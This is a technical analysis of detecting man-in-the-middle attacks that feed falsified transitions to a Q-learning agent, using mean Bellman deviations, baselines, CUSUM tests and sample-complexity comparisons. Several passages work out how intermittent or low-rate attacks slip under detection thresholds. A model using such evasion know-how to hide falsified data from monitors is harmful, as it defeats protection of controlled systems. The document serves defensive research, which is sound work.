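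But the qualification doesn't make the claim true in general. For a given policy, the relevant number is the largest drift among the pairs the agent keeps visiting. For a guarantee over all policies, it is the smallest value that this largest drift can take. That value equals Φ_min only if some policy can confine the agent to pairs where the drift is no larger than the minimum. The two-state machine has one action and therefore one policy, which visits both states again and again, in reality and in the attacker's simulation.

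Replacing Φ_min with the largest drift among repeatedly visited pairs gives a better sufficient condition, and the proof stays the same. The condition is still not necessary, because the bounds assume a worst case that may be impossible, in which the agent overrates a pair while underrating all the states that can follow. In the example, G often follows G, so an error about G enters with both signs and partly cancels. At ε̄ = 0.05 even the improved condition fails, since 0.125 is less than 0.15. Yet for every combination of errors up to 0.05, the attacked mean at G is at least 0.085, above the threshold of 0.075. Detection may therefore be certain even when the bounds overlap and the theorem does not guarantee it.

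### How the agent could know its own error

If ε̄ is too small, the agent's errors can cause false alarms that more data will not remove. If it is too large, the test loses sensitivity: an agent with perfect values that cautiously sets ε̄ = 0.1 has a threshold of 0.15 and misses the drift of 0.125. Rani and Franceschetti set the threshold at (1 + γ)ε in their simulation of the walker but do not explain where ε came from. The designer of a simulation can compute the error by solving the Bellman equation for Q*, but an agent in the field has no Q* to compare its values with.

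For practical use, they again suggest the bootstrap. The agent would resample its training data many times, learn a table from each sample, and measure how much the tables differ. It can't do this if it has kept only its values and not the recorded transitions. The bootstrap also measures only the variation due to random data. If training stopped too early or never covered some pairs, all the tables could share the same error and differ little.

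Another candidate is the deviation itself, measured during a trusted period. Write b for the largest absolute mean deviation over all pairs on clean data. The bound derived above says that b is at most (1 + γ)ε. In the other direction, the error Q̂ − Q* at any pair equals the mean deviation there minus γp(v − v̂), and hence is at most b + γε in size. At the pair with the largest error this gives ε ≤ b + γε, so that

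b/(1 + γ) ≤ ε ≤ b/(1 − γ)

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* proves the corresponding inequality for the values of a fixed policy and shows that both of its bounds can be reached. With γ = 0.99, if the largest Bellman error is 1, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) notes that bounding the gap in the optimal Bellman equation also bounds the distance to the optimal values.

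In principle, then, the agent could set ε̄ = b/(1 − γ). The threshold would become b · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 3b for γ = 0.5. For γ = 0.99 it is 199b, so the agent would have to tolerate means up to 199 times as large as the largest one it saw on clean data.

This bound also requires clean data for every pair. If relevant transitions are missing, the Bellman error on the data no longer bounds the value error. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* gives a minimal example in which all rewards are zero, so all true values are zero, and the data contain only a move from one state to another. If the estimate is C for the first state and C/γ for the second, the Bellman error on the data is zero, but the value error at the first state is C, which can be arbitrarily large.

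Something similar can happen to an agent that explores too little. If it has never discovered that some action is much better than its usual one, its table can exactly match the rewards from its usual behaviour. Every mean deviation it records is then zero, even though Q̂ is far below Q*.

Such mismatches occur in simulated robots as well as in constructed examples. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* compared a method that minimizes the squared Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly adjusts the values towards one-step targets. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, with training data from a slightly randomized policy, direct minimization reached a mean squared Bellman error of about 2, compared with roughly 1,376 for fitted Q-evaluation. Yet the average value error was 36 percent of the average true value for direct minimization and 13 percent for fitted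 Q-evaluation.

The deviation still has some use as a relative measure. In the same experiments, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among value functions trained by one algorithm and tested on data from the policy in question. An agent might therefore use the deviation to judge whether further training has helped, but it would not get a number for ε̄. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses Bellman errors on held-out episodes to diagnose whether a class of functions can represent the values. It squares the errors, so when transitions are random, the result also includes the ordinary variation in the next state.

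Under stronger assumptions, ε can be bounded directly. *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning* (Khamaru, Xia et al., 2022) derives an upper limit, computable from data, on the largest gap between Q̂ and Q*. Its main term is the standard deviation of the one-sample estimate of the Bellman equation's right-hand side, taken at the pair where that estimate varies most and divided by √n and by 1 − γ, where n is the number of samples per pair. Constants and smaller terms account for the confidence level and for error in estimating the standard deviation. In simulations of a two-state problem with two actions, with 1,000 runs per setting, the true error was consistently below the computed limit.

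The theorem requires n independent samples from every state-action pair, a known limit on the size of the reward noise, and a learning algorithm with a suitable accuracy guarantee, such as a variance-reduced form of Q-learning. For the walker's 33 pairs and a confidence of 90 percent, it applies only with about 700 or more samples per pair. If γ were 0.99 instead of 0.4, it would need at least 2.5 million per pair. An agent that learns from a single trajectory can't choose to sample all pairs equally, and the limit on reward noise rules out the infinite-variance noise that Rani and Franceschetti allow. Still, for a small system with a simulator or a resettable test rig, the theorem gives a principled way to obtain ε̄.

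### Why the sign of the error matters

Even an exact value of ε would not settle how well the test works, because errors of the same size can help or hinder it. Suppose that the agent's values in the two-state example are all wrong by 0.1 in the same direction. On genuine feedback, the mean at each state is then (1 − γ) times the error, or 0.05 in size. The threshold is 0.15 in either case, and the attack adds its drift of 0.125 at G:

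| Agent's values | Mean at G, no attack | Mean at G, attack | Threshold | Breach declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.1 too low | −0.05 | 0.075 | 0.15 | No |

The two agents are equally inaccurate and face the same attacker, but only the one that overestimates its future rewards detects the attack. More generally, an agent that overestimates every value by c detects a positive drift if it exceeds 2γc, while an agent that underestimates every value by c detects it only if it exceeds 2c.

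The roles are reversed for negative drifts, which flattering reports cause. This case may be more worrying, because Q-learning takes a maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to make its values too high.

The threshold has to cover the worst combination of errors, but the agent could have measured their net effect at each pair. Before the attack, the mean at G was 0.05 in one case and −0.05 in the other, and the attack moved it by 0.125 in both.

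### Subtracting a trusted baseline

This suggests a different test. After training, the agent freezes Q̂ and records the mean deviation at every pair over a further trusted period. During monitoring, it subtracts this baseline from the new mean at the same pair. The agent's estimate for the pair enters both means and drops out, so that under attack the difference converges to

(p − p̂)(r + γv̂)

Without an attack, p̂ equals p and the difference tends to zero, no matter how inaccurate the table is. So the threshold no longer needs an allowance for ε and only has to cover sampling noise, which now comes from both periods.

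The agent's errors still affect how large an attack appears, because the drift is computed with v̂ instead of v. This substitution changes the drift by at most γε times the sum of the absolute differences between p and p̂. At G that sum is 0.4, so with ε = 0.1 the drift of 0.125 can shrink by no more than 0.02. The published guarantee requires a drift above 0.3 for the same ε.

This test follows directly from Rani and Franceschetti's formulas but appears to be unpublished. They use the difference between the two limits to ask how an attacker should estimate the transition probabilities to stay hidden. Their detector, however, uses the uncorrected means.

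The subtraction also means that the test no longer relies on the Bellman equation. The test now compares the average of r + γV̂(x′) in two periods, and V̂ only assigns a score to each next state. These scores need not be accurate, but they must differ between the states that the attacker reports too often and those it reports too rarely. In the example, the difference at G is 0.1 × (V̂(G) − V̂(B)), so the test would detect the attack just as well if the two values were swapped, but would miss it completely if every value were zero.

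In a small enough environment, counting transitions over the trusted period would reveal more. The baseline needs less memory because it stores only one extra number per state-action pair, the same amount as the Q-table.

The trusted data should be separate from the training data, because Q̂ partly fits the noise in the data it was trained on. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points to the same effect when it warns that Bellman errors may be small on training data and large on held-out data. The agent must also visit each pair often enough in both periods, because the old threshold applies to any pair without a baseline.

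The nearest published precedent is *DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues, 2023), which monitors the temporal-difference errors of a learned policy that routes packets between moving nodes in a radio network. Yahja and colleagues point out that these errors need not be zero in normal operation, because the detector only has to recognize a departure from their usual pattern. The detector first collects errors from normal operation and records how far each lies from its nearest neighbours among them. It then measures the same distance for each new error, checks how unusual that distance is, and raises an alarm when enough evidence has accumulated. The policy had trained on networks of 12 nodes without interference. Yahja and colleagues report persistent changes in the errors when a jammer kept transmitters from receiving acknowledgements, and when the network grew to 50 nodes.

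Their baseline pools the errors from all situations instead of keeping a mean for each state-action pair, and the detector looks for individual errors unlike any in the normal data. This suits detecting a jammer, which creates situations that are new to the policy, but it would not suit detecting the attack on the two-state machine, where every deviation also occurs in normal operation and only the frequencies change.

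*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) also uses a baseline and no model of the environment, but it does not use values. It treats trajectories as sequences of symbols and measures how many edits separate new sequences from old ones. It is meant to detect genuine changes in the environment, which would also set off a test based on the mean Bellman deviation. If wear makes a machine's good state less persistent, the difference from the baseline is the same as when an attacker simulates that change.

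## False alarms, delay and attacks that come and go

Subtracting a baseline removes most of the effect of the agent's learning errors but leaves the noise in its data. The published guarantees don't cover this noise because they apply in the limit of infinitely many visits to each state-action pair. An agent that must decide after a few hundred visits needs a margin to allow for random variation. It must also choose how much past data to average over, which matters when an attack starts late or comes and goes.

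### A margin for chance

Suppose the rewards of the two-state machine carry random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single deviation at the good state G then has a variance of 0.25 from the reward noise and 0.035 from the random next state, so its standard deviation is about 0.53. The average of n such deviations has a standard error of 0.53/√n. An attacker who lowers the probability that G persists from 0.9 to 0.7 shifts the mean by 0.125, which is three standard errors after about 160 visits.

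A reliable test takes longer. If the threshold is also set at three standard errors, the mean under attack would fall below it about half the time. The threshold must also cover the agent's value errors, which can contribute up to (1 + γ)ε̄ = 0.03 in the example. With a threshold of 0.03 plus three standard errors, an agent with exact values needs about 840 visits to G to detect the attack with 98 percent probability.

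These figures treat the average as normally distributed, which can be badly wrong after few visits. Without reward noise, the same calculation puts the shift of 0.125 at three standard errors after only 20 visits. But six drops from G to B in 20 visits are enough to give a mean of 0.125, and a genuine machine has about a 1.1 percent chance of at least that many, eight times the chance under the normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the distribution except that the deviations stay within a known range, here 0.625. With this inequality, it takes 83 visits to ensure that a chance shift of 0.125 is as rare as a shift of three standard errors would be under the normal distribution.

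The algorithm reacts to the largest mean in the table, so more pairs make a false alarm more likely. In the baseline test, the threshold is the margin alone, and a single mean deviates by more than three standard errors with a probability of 0.27 percent. Among the walker's 33 pairs, at least one does so about 8.5 percent of the time if their errors are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted probability by the number of pairs. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 0.27 percent then requires a margin of about 3.9 standard errors and roughly 70 percent more visits. The required number of visits grows slowly as pairs are added. A million pairs would need a margin of just under six standard errors, or four times the original number of visits.

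Rani and Franceschetti's algorithm includes a pruning step but does not specify it. A separate margin for each pair can also serve this purpose. After one visit to G, the margin of three standard errors is 1.6, so a single drop to B cannot cause an alarm. After 1,000 visits, the margin is 0.05. Alternatively, the agent can use a fixed cut-off by choosing the smallest drift worth detecting and discarding every pair whose margin is still larger than that drift. For a drift of 0.125 at G, the cut-off is the 160 visits calculated above, before any correction for multiple pairs.

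These numbers can be calculated only if the noise is limited in some way. Suppose the reward noise is −0.1 on almost every step and about +100,000 once in a million steps, so its mean is zero. During its first 10,000 visits to a pair, the agent will most likely never see the large value. Its mean deviation there will then be too high by 0.1, and it will declare a breach on genuine feedback even if its values are exact. This noise still has a finite standard deviation, about 100, from which the agent could calculate that it needs nearly six million visits. When the variance is infinite, as Rani and Franceschetti allow, there is no standard error to put into the formula.

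One remedy is to use only the sign of each observation, so that an outlier counts no more than any other observation. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, did this for simulated data streams with heavy-tailed noise. Their tests identified nearly all the changed streams by the end of monitoring. The method requires observations symmetric around zero before the change, which Bellman deviations generally are not. On the genuine machine without reward noise, nine out of ten deviations at G are negative. The agent would have to compare the share of negative deviations with that in a trusted period, but this share can stay the same when the mean changes.

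### Attacks that start late or pause

So far, the attack has covered the whole record under test. Rani and Franceschetti also consider an attack that starts after the agent has begun monitoring, and prove that any finite delay leaves the limit of the mean unchanged. Their proof splits the mean into the parts from before and after the attack starts. As the attack continues, the earlier part's share shrinks to zero.

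How long this takes depends on how much clean data the agent has accumulated. Suppose that it has made 10,000 clean visits to G and uses the asymptotic threshold of 0.03. If its values are exact, the lifetime average is 0.125m/(10,000 + m) after m attacked visits, which exceeds the threshold after about 3,160. In the worst case that the published bounds allow, the agent's errors hold the clean mean at −0.03 and the attacked mean at 0.095. Detection is then assured only when

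(−0.03 · 10,000 + 0.095m) / (10,000 + m) > 0.03

which requires more than 9,200 attacked visits, even without sampling noise. The delay is proportional to the clean record. After a million clean visits it would be over 920,000, so an agent that has operated safely for longer takes longer to notice that something has gone wrong.

For an attack that switches on and off, Rani and Franceschetti define ν as the long-run fraction of time during which it is active. The drift in the limit shrinks by this factor, and the information-advantage condition becomes

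νΦ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄

If the attacker falsifies 20 percent of the visits to G, the drift there falls from 0.125 to 0.025, which is below the threshold of 0.03. An agent with exact values will therefore never detect the attack from its lifetime average. These bounds guarantee detection only if the attacker falsifies more than 48 percent of the visits. Rani and Franceschetti write that the algorithm needs a slight modification for such attacks, but their theorem changes only the condition.

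The theorem measures ν over all time steps, but the mean at a pair depends on the share of visits to that pair that occur during an attack, which can differ from ν. The real machine spends 83 percent of its time in G, while the attacker's simulation spends only 63 percent there. An attack that is active for 20 percent of the time, in long spells, therefore affects only 16 percent of the visits to G and shifts the mean by 0.020, rather than the 0.025 expected if it affected 20 percent of them. The proof also treats every step as either genuine or simulated. When an attack stops, the real machine may be in a different state from the simulated one, in which case the agent observes a jump that follows neither set of probabilities. Frequent switching produces many such jumps, which could make detection easier.

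### Windows and cumulative sums

Averaging only the most recent visits prevents a long clean record from diluting a late attack. With a window of 1,000 visits to G, three standard errors are 0.051 and the threshold is 0.081. The mean in the window reaches this threshold after about 650 attacked visits, however long the agent ran before the attack. A shorter window fills with attacked visits sooner but needs a wider margin. With 100 visits the threshold would be 0.19, which is above the attacked mean, so the agent would detect the attack only if noise pushed the mean in the window over the threshold.

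A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids a fixed window length. After each visit to a pair, the agent adds the deviation minus an allowance k to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The agent raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. For the attack on G, a natural choice for k is 0.0625, halfway between the largest mean on genuine feedback (0.03) and the smallest under attack (0.095). Genuine deviations then lower the total on average, while the attack raises it by 0.0625 per visit if the agent's values are exact. A second total with the signs reversed covers negative shifts. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes the CUSUM as an adaptive window against small but persistent attacks. It also explains the usual measure of false alarms, the average run length, which is the expected time until an alarm when nothing is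 wrong.

The limit h sets the balance between false alarms and delay. If the noise is roughly normal, h = 40 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 visits, and h = 61 guarantees a million. Averaged over the noise, the number of attacked visits before an alarm is then approximately as follows:

| Test at G, exact values | After 10,000 clean visits | After 100,000 clean visits |
|---|---|---|
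| Lifetime average, threshold 0.03 | 3,160 | 31,600 |
| Window of 1,000 visits, threshold 0.081 | 650 | 650 |
| CUSUM, h = 40 | 650 | 650 |
| CUSUM, h = 61 | 970 | 970 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer thus lengthens the delay by only half, because h grows with the logarithm of the run length. The size of the shift has a larger effect. Dandapanthula and Ramdas proved that, for independent streams of normal observations with variance one, the smallest achievable delay approaches 2 log(1/α)/μ² as the permitted error rate α tends to zero, where μ is the shift in the mean. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay. In their model, too, a late change does not increase the bound on the delay.

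Both methods help against an intermittent attack only if its active spells are long enough. If the attacker falsifies 1,000 visits to G and then leaves 4,000 alone, a window of 1,000 eventually contains only falsified visits, and the CUSUM rises by about 62 during the spell. If the spells last 100 visits with pauses of 400, the window shows a mean of only 0.025, and the CUSUM loses during each pause what it gained during the spell. The baseline test could still detect a shift of 0.025 because it needs no allowance for value errors, but the shift would take about 4,100 visits to reach three standard errors, even with a baseline long enough to add no noise.

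### What a false-alarm guarantee can promise

Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that an agent that monitors indefinitely with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing has changed. They therefore propose limiting the probability of error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. An operator who plans to monitor for 100,000 steps and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm needs an average run length of two million steps. For the attack on G, this requires h = 64 and leads to a delay of about 1,000 attacked visits.

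In one simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas monitored 100 streams for 400 time steps. When no stream changed, separate tests without a correction for the number of streams raised a false alarm in 97 percent of runs. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 3 percent, but when ten streams changed, it increased the average time to identify eight of them from 61 to 104 observations. Each of these streams delivered an observation at every step, whereas the walker updates only one state-action pair per step. Therefore, if every pair's CUSUM guarantees an average run length of 10,000 visits, the whole table has an average run length of at least 10,000 steps. The agent still needs the correction when it examines all the means at once at the end of a record.

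*E-detectors* (2022) offers another way to combine pairs. It uses nonnegative running statistics whose expected value grows no faster than the monitoring time. The average of several such statistics has the same property, so an agent could raise a single alarm from the average over all pairs without having to identify where the feedback went wrong.

Other researchers fix a time horizon and limit the probability of a false alarm within it. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, minimize the latency, the time within which the test detects a change with a prescribed high probability. Their two tests don't require knowledge of the distribution before or after the change, and their latency grows with the horizon at the best possible rate. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm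 Probability* (2025) adds a lower bound on the latency of every detector with the same error limits.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning in environments that change abruptly at unknown times. It restarts a learning algorithm whenever a test detects a change. For every combination of state, action and position in the episode, it monitors one stream of rewards and, for each possible next state, another stream recording whether that state occurred. Gerogiannis and colleagues call the method model-free, but the next-state streams contain transition data that a plain Q-learner lacks. The Bellman deviation would need only one stream per state-action pair, but it would miss changes that do not affect the expected value.

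DARLING also deals with pairs that the agent rarely visits. At regular intervals it runs a probing episode, choosing all actions at random and using the results only to detect changes. The theory assumes that random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability. Such probing would help a Bellman test too, because a passive monitor cannot detect some changes. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers faults that leave the distribution of observed trajectories unchanged under the agent's current policy.

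A mathematical guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that MASTER, an earlier method that looks for violations of expected learning performance, would need at least 1.4 × 10^19 episodes in their tabular setting before its test could trigger. They also found an error in MASTER's proof. In their 50,000-episode experiments, DARLING earned more reward than all the competing methods, but cumulative reward doesn't show how often DARLING's alarms were correct.

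### Calibrating a test on recorded episodes

The margins above require knowing roughly how the noise behaves. An agent with a large trusted record can instead measure how often a test would have raised a false alarm on that record. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a trained agent with a fixed policy. Their test uses only the rewards, which vary during an episode and are strongly correlated from one step to the next.

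They treat each episode of T steps as a list of T rewards, and estimate the mean and covariance of these lists from trusted episodes. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the new rewards. The weights come from the inverse of the covariance matrix, so steps with noisy rewards generally count for less. If the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step, no other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the drop. A second version of the test covers drops that affect only some steps.

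To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the trusted record and join them into an artificial monitoring period. They run all the planned tests on it and record the most extreme result. After many repetitions, they choose the threshold that would have caused a false alarm in 5 percent of these periods. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them, and simulating the complete procedure accounts for repeated testing and for windows of different lengths.

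The experiments used a simulated pendulum, running robot and humanoid, with between 3,000 and 10,000 trusted episodes for each. False alarms occurred in close to 5 percent of monitoring periods of 30 or 50 episodes, as intended. When Greenberg and Mannor increased the penalty on the agent's control actions, their tests detected every case, usually within a few episodes. A test of the simple average missed the change in the pendulum even when the penalty was tripled. The test for a uniform drop did poorly when the pendulum was made longer, because the rewards it weighted most heavily rose slightly while most others fell. A combination of several tests gave reasonable results in every scenario.

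The same calibration should work for the largest mean Bellman deviation, since the procedure accepts any statistic. A single threshold would then account for the agent's value errors, the number of pairs and the uneven visits, without an estimate of ε̄. The agent would have to keep its trusted episodes as well as its values.

Monitoring rewards alone would miss some tampering that the Bellman deviation reveals. For example, the attacker who simulates the two-state machine at half speed shifts the mean deviation at the bad state B but leaves the average reward unchanged.

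### Testing whether Q* has changed

The model-free test in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the Bellman deviation. It uses recorded trajectories to test whether the optimal Q-function stayed constant. For every candidate change time, it learns one Q-function from the data before that time and another from the data after it. The statistic is the largest difference between the two over all candidate times, with less weight on times near either end of the record. One version averages the difference over the state-action pairs in the data. Another takes the largest difference, and a third takes the largest after dividing each difference by its standard error, so that poorly estimated pairs are less likely to dominate.

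Li and colleagues estimate how large the statistic can become by chance. They multiply the temporal-difference errors by random numbers from a standard normal distribution and recompute the statistic, 2,000 times in their simulations. They prove that the false-alarm rate approaches its nominal level as the amount of data grows, and that the test detects any change much larger than the estimation error. Errors in approximating Q* need not cause false alarms, because they affect both Q-functions alike and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Subtracting a trusted baseline from the Bellman deviation works for a similar reason. The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that every state has a single best action, among other conditions.

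In the limit, this test and an exact Bellman test respond to the same changes. If the value drift is zero at every pair, the old Q* still satisfies the Bellman equation under the new probabilities, and since that equation has only one solution, Q* has not changed. If the drift is nonzero anywhere, Q* has changed. In practice, the test by Li and colleagues needs no Q̂ from a trusted period, but it must learn two Q-functions for every candidate time. It also compares one part of the record with another, so it cannot detect an attack that covers the whole record.

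Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 25 or 100 subjects over 100 time steps, with a change halfway. It controlled false alarms at the nominal 5 percent level and detected abrupt changes more readily than gradual ones. In a second simulation, the test rejected too often when the examined stretch began exactly at the change. The dynamics were constant within that stretch, but the first few states still reflected the old dynamics. Starting five steps later solved the problem. A monitor that starts collecting data immediately after a known change, such as a repair, could have the same difficulty.

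They also applied the test to 26 weeks of data from medical interns who received phone messages encouraging physical activity. It found a change among interns in emergency medicine, evidence of two changes in paediatrics and none in family practice. For the emergency group, a messaging policy learned only from data after the change performed better by an estimated 130 to 170 steps a day. The alarm was raised without any attack, perhaps because people respond differently to such messages after receiving them for months.

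### Alarms without an attack

Every test in this section detects change regardless of cause, so ordinary wear can set off an alarm as easily as an attack can. The changes to gravity, mass and control cost in Greenberg and Mannor's experiments, for example, were not attacks. Rani and Franceschetti treat environmental change as a separate safety problem and leave it to future work.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) flags a change when a robot's prediction errors for its observations or rewards move more than three standard deviations from their running mean. A robot that has to adapt to a changed environment should then keep learning. Under a man-in-the-middle attack, however, further learning would train the agent on the attacker's simulation until the deviations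 disappeared. An operator therefore needs evidence from outside the compromised link, such as a direct inspection of the plant, before allowing the agent to retrain.

An alarm can occur even when neither the plant nor the best policy has changed. Designers sometimes speed up learning by adding a bonus to the rewards. In potential-based reward shaping, they assign a number h(x) to every state x, and a move from x to x′ earns the extra reward γh(x′) − h(x). This subtracts h(x) from the optimal Q-value of every action in state x, so their ranking stays the same. But if the agent tests the new rewards against its old Q-table, the mean deviation at each state-action pair shifts by h(x) minus γ times the average of h over the next states.

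In the two-state example, let h be 0.2 at G and 0 at B. The mean at G rises by 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.11, and the mean at B falls by 0.05. Both shifts exceed the threshold of 0.03, although the agent has no reason to behave differently. If the designer announces the change, the agent can correct for it by subtracting h(x) from every entry of Q̂ for state x. Each deviation then returns to exactly what it would have been without the bonus.

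## How long the agent must learn to stay ahead of the attacker

The examples so far fixed the attacker's error in advance, for instance at an estimate of 0.7 where the true probability was 0.9. In practice, this error depends on how long the attacker has watched, just as the agent's value error depends on how long it has trained. Rani and Franceschetti (2026) compare the two learning speeds and find that to detect an attacker who has watched for t_b steps, the agent must have trained for a time t_a proportional to t_b. They also conclude that no detection method can improve on this requirement by more than a constant factor.

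### What the attacker learns by counting

The attacker in this analysis estimates transition probabilities by counting. For each state-action pair, it estimates the probability of a next state as the number of times that state followed the pair, divided by the number of visits to the pair. If it has never seen a pair, it assigns the same probability to every state.

With these estimates, the attacker's average worth of the next state (reward plus discounted value) is simply the average over the next states it happened to see. The value drift is the gap between the true mean and this sample average, so its typical size is

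s/√n_b

where n_b is the number of visits the attacker saw and s is the standard deviation of the next state's worth. At the good state G of the two-state machine, s is 0.19. For the walker that tries to stay at the centre, it is 0.29. After 100 visits, the typical drifts are 0.019 and 0.029, and after 10,000 visits they are ten times smaller. The attacker who caused a drift of 0.125 at G must have watched only briefly, because after 100 visits an error of that size would be almost seven standard deviations.

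The drift can be much larger for state-action pairs that the attacker has never seen. If the attacker has no record of the walker trying to stay at the centre and assumes that all eleven positions are equally likely to follow, the drift for that pair is 1.26, more than forty times the typical drift after 100 visits.

Rani and Franceschetti prove that counting is the attacker's best strategy for minimizing the expected squared drift. Their proof relies on a theorem from *Efficient Estimation of Transition Probabilities in a Markov Chain* (Bai, 1975), which compares only unbiased estimators, assumes that every transition has positive probability, and depends on the rule that ends the recording. The walker violates the positive-probability assumption because it can reach at most five positions in one step. Frequencies from a recording of fixed length are also biased. For example, an attacker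 who sees just two transitions, starting from G, will on average estimate the persistence of G at 0.855 instead of 0.9.

A biased estimate can also be better than plain counting. At the bad state B, where both transitions have probability 0.5, an attacker who has seen ten visits could lower the mean squared drift by about 30 percent by adding one imaginary transition of each kind to its counts. Counting is therefore not strictly optimal, but such gains vanish as the recording gets longer, and the drift still shrinks like 1/√n_b.

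### The published ratio

The agent's value error also shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, at least for a well-tuned learning algorithm. Rani and Franceschetti define a method's detection efficiency, where lower is better, as the smallest training time t_a at which the agent detects, with probability 1 − δ, an attacker that has t_b steps of experience.

Suppose that there are K state-action pairs and that agent and attacker each see all of them equally often. The drift is then of order √(K/t_b). For the agent's error, Rani and Franceschetti use √(K/((1 − γ)³t_a)). Detection requires the drift to exceed (1 + γ) times the agent's error, up to a constant. Squaring both sides and solving for t_a gives

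t_a > t_b · (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³

The number of pairs cancels, so a larger environment slows the agent and the attacker equally. The required ratio of the agent's learning time to the attacker's rises steeply with the discount factor. It is about 9 at γ = 0.4, the value used in the simulation. It reaches 3,610 at γ = 0.9 and nearly 4 million at γ = 0.99. Taken literally, the last figure means that an attacker who had eavesdropped for an hour could deceive any agent with less than 450 years of training.

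The cube in the denominator does not come from the source the proof cites. That source, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020), analyses a model-based algorithm and bounds the reward it loses during learning rather than the error in its Q-table. The matching result for Q-tables goes back to *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar and Munos, 2012), which proves that a model-based method with a simulator can reach an error of ε with about K/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants.

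Ordinary Q-learning is slower. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that the training it needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) when there are at least two actions, and constructed a four-state environment where this is unavoidable. The cause is its tendency to overestimate. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for errors below Q*, the required training still grows only with the cube. The extra training is needed to control values that are too high, which are also the ones that best hide flattering feedback.

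A variance-reduced form of Q-learning restores the cubic scaling for errors of at most 1. In each stage, it uses a batch of samples to set a reference estimate of the values, then learns only corrections to that reference. An agent could use this algorithm and still apply the Bellman test, but the simulation uses a different one.

### Constants that depend on the discount factor

The published ratio leaves out several constants. The information-advantage condition requires the drift to exceed twice (1 + γ)ε, and including this factor of 2 quadruples the training time. The ratio also omits a more important factor, the size of r + γv, which lists what each next state is worth. The proof of the attacker's 1/√t_b rate includes this factor, but the comparison drops it. With rewards between 0 and 1, a state can be worth up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, so the omitted factor can grow with γ.

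Only differences between next states contribute to the drift. If these differences grew in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the drift would too, and the published ratio would shrink to (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ), which is about 400 at γ = 0.99. The differences stay small in an environment where earlier states soon stop affecting later ones, but the agent also learns more easily there, because the same differences cause the noise in its updates.

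A fairer comparison uses the same standard deviation s on both sides. The error limit by Khamaru and colleagues has a main term of s/((1 − γ)√n_a) after n_a visits to each pair, where s belongs to the noisiest pair. If the drift there is s/√n_b, then s cancels and the agent needs more than

4(1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)²

times as many visits as the attacker. This assumes rewards without noise of their own, since such noise would slow down the agent but not an attacker who only counts transitions. Without the 4, which the published ratio also leaves out, the three versions compare as follows:

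| γ | Published ratio | With the rate of ordinary Q-learning | With equal noise on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3,610 | 36,100 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 4 million | 396 million | 39,600 |

None of these columns predicts the training time for a particular system, but it can be calculated directly for the two-state machine. If the agent uses its data as efficiently as it can, its typical error at B is 0.45/√n_a, and the attacker's typical drift there is 0.31/√n_b. With γ = 0.5, the drift exceeds 2(1 + γ) times the error once the agent has about 18 times as many visits as the attacker. The published ratio for γ = 0.5 also happens to be 18, though it was not meant to be exact.

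The agent must learn for longer if it visits some pairs much less often than others. For an agent that learns from one continuous trajectory, Chen and colleagues replace the number of pairs with 1/μ, where μ is the share of time spent at the least-visited pair. If the walker takes a random action one time in ten and otherwise stays at the centre, it tries "stay" there 28 times as often as "left". The threshold depends on the largest error in the table, so a poorly explored entry for "left" also makes drift at "stay" harder to detect.

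### When the learning rate breaks the rule

The race is proportional only if the agent's error shrinks like 1/√t_a. The simulated agent used a learning rate of 1/n on its nth visit to a state-action pair, which satisfies Watkins and Dayan's conditions for convergence but can make convergence extremely slow. This rate gives equal weight to every past target, including early ones that the agent computed from very poor value estimates.

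If all entries of the table start too high by the same amount and the agent updates them equally often, the nth round of updates multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/n. Reducing the error tenfold takes 13 rounds at γ = 0.4 but about five billion at γ = 0.9. With a learning rate of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), which gives early targets less weight, 90 rounds are enough at γ = 0.9.

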